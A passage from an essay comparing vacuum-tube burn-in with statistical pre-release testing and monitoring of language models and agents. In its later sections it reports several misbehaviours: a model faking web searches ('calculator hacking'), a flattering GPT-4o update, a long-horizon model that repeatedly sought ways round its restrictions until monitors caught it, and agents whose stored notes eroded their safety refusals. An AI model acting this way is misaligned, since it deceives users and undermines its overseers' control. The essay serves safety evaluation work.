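SEAC's tubes are a closer parallel to a brittle learned part than Whirlwind's ageing tubes are. Heater voltage varied across SEAC's racks, so a tube that worked in one socket could fail in another on the same day. The staff therefore tested tubes at a heater voltage below the lowest in the racks. A model can likewise be affected by moving between busy and quiet servers, or from one type of chip to another, and a developer can test it under a wider range of conditions than it will normally run in.

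Yuan and colleagues give an example of what such a test could find. In one set-up, a model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91, so it wrote "know". In another, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64, and the rest of the answer was different. A tester who saw only the first set-up might have thought a lead of almost six points was safe. Running the same text in several set-ups, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did, shows how large a lead must be for the model's choice of word to stay the same.

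This method does not find wrong answers that a model prefers by a wide margin. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that both gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. The sample was too small to establish that they agreed more often than chance would predict, but high confidence is enough for a wrong answer to escape a search for near-ties, because a small disturbance would leave it unchanged. A tube circuit that was far beyond its threshold would fail an ordinary test calculation at normal voltage. The equivalent test for a model is a question with a known answer, which reveals the fault only if somebody has thought to ask it.

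## Can a trial period do for a model what burn-in did for tubes?

Burn-in improved a stock of tubes by removing the weak ones. A developer can't sort copies of a neural network this way, because all the copies are identical. Running a network with fixed weights for longer doesn't improve it either. As long as people keep asking it the same kinds of things, its failure rate stays constant (a Weibull shape of 1), so burn-in achieves nothing.

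Running a model for longer does not by itself reveal more faults. If a developer sends a model the same 100 questions every day for a month, the answers on the last day can differ from those on the first only because the model chooses its words partly at random. The value of a trial depends on how many different inputs it contains. If one request in 1,000 triggers a fault, a trial with 10,000 different requests will almost certainly include one that does, but a trial that sends 100 requests 100 times each has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one.

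### The rule of three

If a network fails on a share *p* of requests, and the requests are independent of one another, the chance that it handles *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean trial would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

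*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a model that handles 10,000 trial requests without a failure may still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At a million requests a day, that would mean 300 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trial can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three million requests without a failure.

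The rule also assumes that the requests resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. If the checkers overlook one failure in five, the limit after 10,000 requests rises to nearly 0.04 per cent. If the developer retrains the network to correct a failure, the count strictly has to start again, because the earlier answers came from a different network.

### Very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before developers of language models did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

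Repairing faults as they appear helps, but not enough. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a program as starting with many faults, each of which causes failures at its own rate. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so they are repaired first. This is the closest that software comes to burn-in, with faults taking the place of weak tubes. As with tubes, the benefit shrinks as testing continues. Between the 40th and 130th failures of a military command system, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

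Littlewood and Strigini also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. If a million copies of such a system ran continuously, each of these faults would cause an error in one of them about every two days.

Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the repair histories of six programs. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed to meet their aircraft requirement would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. They also did not think that voting between separately written programs solved the problem. In a well-known experiment with 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Rare joint failures are also easy to miss. If two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, there is a 92 per cent chance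 that a year-long test will pass without a joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after a clean test. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of another *t* hours without one at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9 per cent. Much greater confidence requires other evidence. Other branches of engineering often get it from overload tests, because a part that survives more stress than it will meet in use should survive normal stress. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that this argument works only if engineers can identify the stress and the system responds to it without sudden jumps, and that software normally meets neither condition.

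### Replies to the argument

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that two groups drew opposite conclusions from this work. Some practitioners rejected probabilities for design faults altogether, believing they tempted people to delude themselves, and wanted better working practices instead. Others agreed that nobody could demonstrate such low failure rates, and used this to defend certifying aircraft software without demonstrating them. Littlewood and Strigini answered that people cannot determine which practices make accidents rare enough without estimating how often accidents will happen.

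They accepted another reply, that cheaper computers allow much larger tests. But the larger the test, the more its result depends on whether the test equipment works and whether the check on each answer is right. They also denied having set the fixed numerical limit that others had attributed to them. What testing can show varies from system to system. In Butler and Finelli's example, if the system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to 1.3 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

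Most uses of language models do not need the reliability required of aircraft, and developers can test many copies at once. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 requests takes 300,000 requests without that failure, which is feasible if a program can judge the answers. The argument matters most for failures so harmful that even one is unacceptable.

### Testing on real traffic

Developers try to get realistic test inputs by taking them from real users. In shadow running, they send a copy of each live request to the new model while the existing model continues to answer users. Users don't see the new model's replies, so its mistakes don't harm them. But they can't react to those replies either, so the trial covers only one reply at a time. Shadow running is harder with an agent because it has to act to finish its task.

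In a staged release, a small share of users get the new version's answers. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests about 10 per cent of traffic, with an automatic return to the old version if quality falls. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5 to 10 per cent for 24 to 48 hours, which would cover 50,000 to 200,000 uses of a service with a million uses a day. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has a 39 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the smallest trial and an 86 per cent chance in the largest.

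Developers can also record traffic and replay it later. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes doing this to decide whether a new version of the software that runs models is ready for service. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used replay to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

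When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. Where replay could be compared with a collection of prompts that had caused trouble in the past, it was right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for the prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and many of the rates had hardly changed.

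The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of their large errors to differences between their test set-up and the live service. They estimated that with a perfectly matched set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

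Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later replayed conversations with that model, their automatic search found the problem, so it would have caught it before release. But this was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so the result shows little about rarer kinds. They acknowledge that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million.

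Replaying real conversations is useful because models seldom classify them as tests. But old conversations may not resemble future ones. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent traffic.

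Agents need something to act on, and running an unreleased one on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past responses from the same tools and read-only access to some services. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, so it could not tell them apart. When the imitating model lacked these aids, the judge chose the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time.

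### What trials have caught and missed

Even a large enough trial can measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. None of the tests measured flattery, and the trial measured approval, which flattery tends to increase, so a trial with ten times as many users would probably have given the same misleading result with more confidence.

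A limited trial worked better in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. It often kept looking for a way round restrictions, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user. The company's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, but staff noticed it because they were monitoring the model during limited internal access. They paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. When they replayed a small set of the incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company restored limited access. The trial kept the unwanted actions from happening on a much larger scale, though it did not prevent the first ones.

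Other faults appear only under conditions the trial leaves out. A bug in Claude Code kept deleting the record of its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch it. Two unrelated changes also made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Similarly, the Air Force's UNIVAC had run for over a year before its first weekend shutdown exposed its vulnerable tubes.

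Anthropic has since promised "soak periods" for some changes, which will run for a while before wider release. A soak period would expose a bug like this one only if some of its sessions sat idle for an hour. Anthropic also promised that more of its staff would use the exact version customers get, which addresses the cause more directly.

A fault can also go unnoticed when a model recovers from the mistakes it causes. In the 2025 statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said its tests had missed three earlier bugs partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer would count a run as a success even if Claude had made a mistake and recovered from it along the way.

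### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three counts every clean answer equally, but some are closer to failure than others. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply at least once if someone sends the same request 10,000 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) call the chance that a particular prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimated it by sampling many answers to the prompt, or by calculating the probability the model gives to one specific harmful answer. Repeating an old input is informative here because a single answer isn't enough to estimate this probability.

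The method then extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores.
3. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The statistical theory of extreme values gives reasons to expect a straight line. If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log *p* by the same factor. With a factor of 2 and invented starting values, the forecast looks like this:

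| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the line predicts that a set of 100,000 prompts will include one that produces a failure in about one of every ten tries.

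Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all their settings. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), against 2.4 for a simpler statistical method. If the 72 per cent and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The dangerous error is a forecast that is too low, which happened 34 per cent of the time with this method and 72 per cent with the simpler one.

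Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, and many of those probabilities were tiny. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for any that contained the key information. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5.

All these figures assume that the prompts a model receives in use come from the same source as the test prompts. This was true in the experiments, because one model had written both sets from the same instructions. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts. Their forecasts also covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but checking this would have been too expensive.

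### Agents that change with use

Elapsed time matters again when a system changes as it works. Many agents keep notes on earlier sessions, and some continue training. Butler and Finelli point out in a footnote that if the failure rate varies with time, testers have to estimate it separately for each age of the system, which takes even more testing.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran agents with fixed weights through 50 to 200 simulated sessions and regularly asked them about facts from earlier ones. Across more than 400 runs, accuracy generally declined. Some agents lost details when they summarised their notes. Others confused similar entries or gave a value that a later session had replaced. Some lost facts when the researchers replaced the model that maintained the notes. An agent could still give a fluent, well-formed reply after losing the fact it needed.

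To locate a fault, Zhu and colleagues first gave the agent the relevant entries from its own notes. If it then answered correctly, the fault was in its search. If not, they gave it the relevant passages from the original sessions. If it answered correctly this time, the agent had recorded the fact badly, and if it was still wrong, the model had misused information it had. Like Whirlwind's section-by-section checks, this narrows down what needs repair.

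Notes can affect safety as well as accuracy. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a set of programming tasks three times and summarise the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4 per cent with the summaries in its instructions, although its weights had not changed. In separate experiments, models that trained on tasks they had generated became gradually less safe over 200 training steps.

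Shao and colleagues also gave leading models invented records of past work, such as ones in which customers had rewarded refunds with high ratings. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best record in more than 60 per cent of cases, even though it harmed the user or the business. The researchers wrote these records to tempt the models, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) calls its own test a worst case for the same reason, and describes the rate in ordinary use as an open problem.

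An agent that gets worse with use has a rising hazard rate, like a tube that is wearing out, so a long trial before release would not improve it. If the agent kept its notes from the trial, it would start work already partly degraded. But a long trial, unlike short tests, can show how soon staff need to repair or clear the notes. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested did extremely well on single questions, but many drifted from their goals under pressure from a long record of earlier work.

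Developers can at least repeat such a trial exactly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes starting every repetition from the same memory and judging later behaviour against what is normal for an agent with that much experience. A developer can save an agent's notes after 200 sessions and start 100 copies from them, each with different requests. Whirlwind's engineers could not copy a worn tube and had to wait thousands of hours for another to wear.
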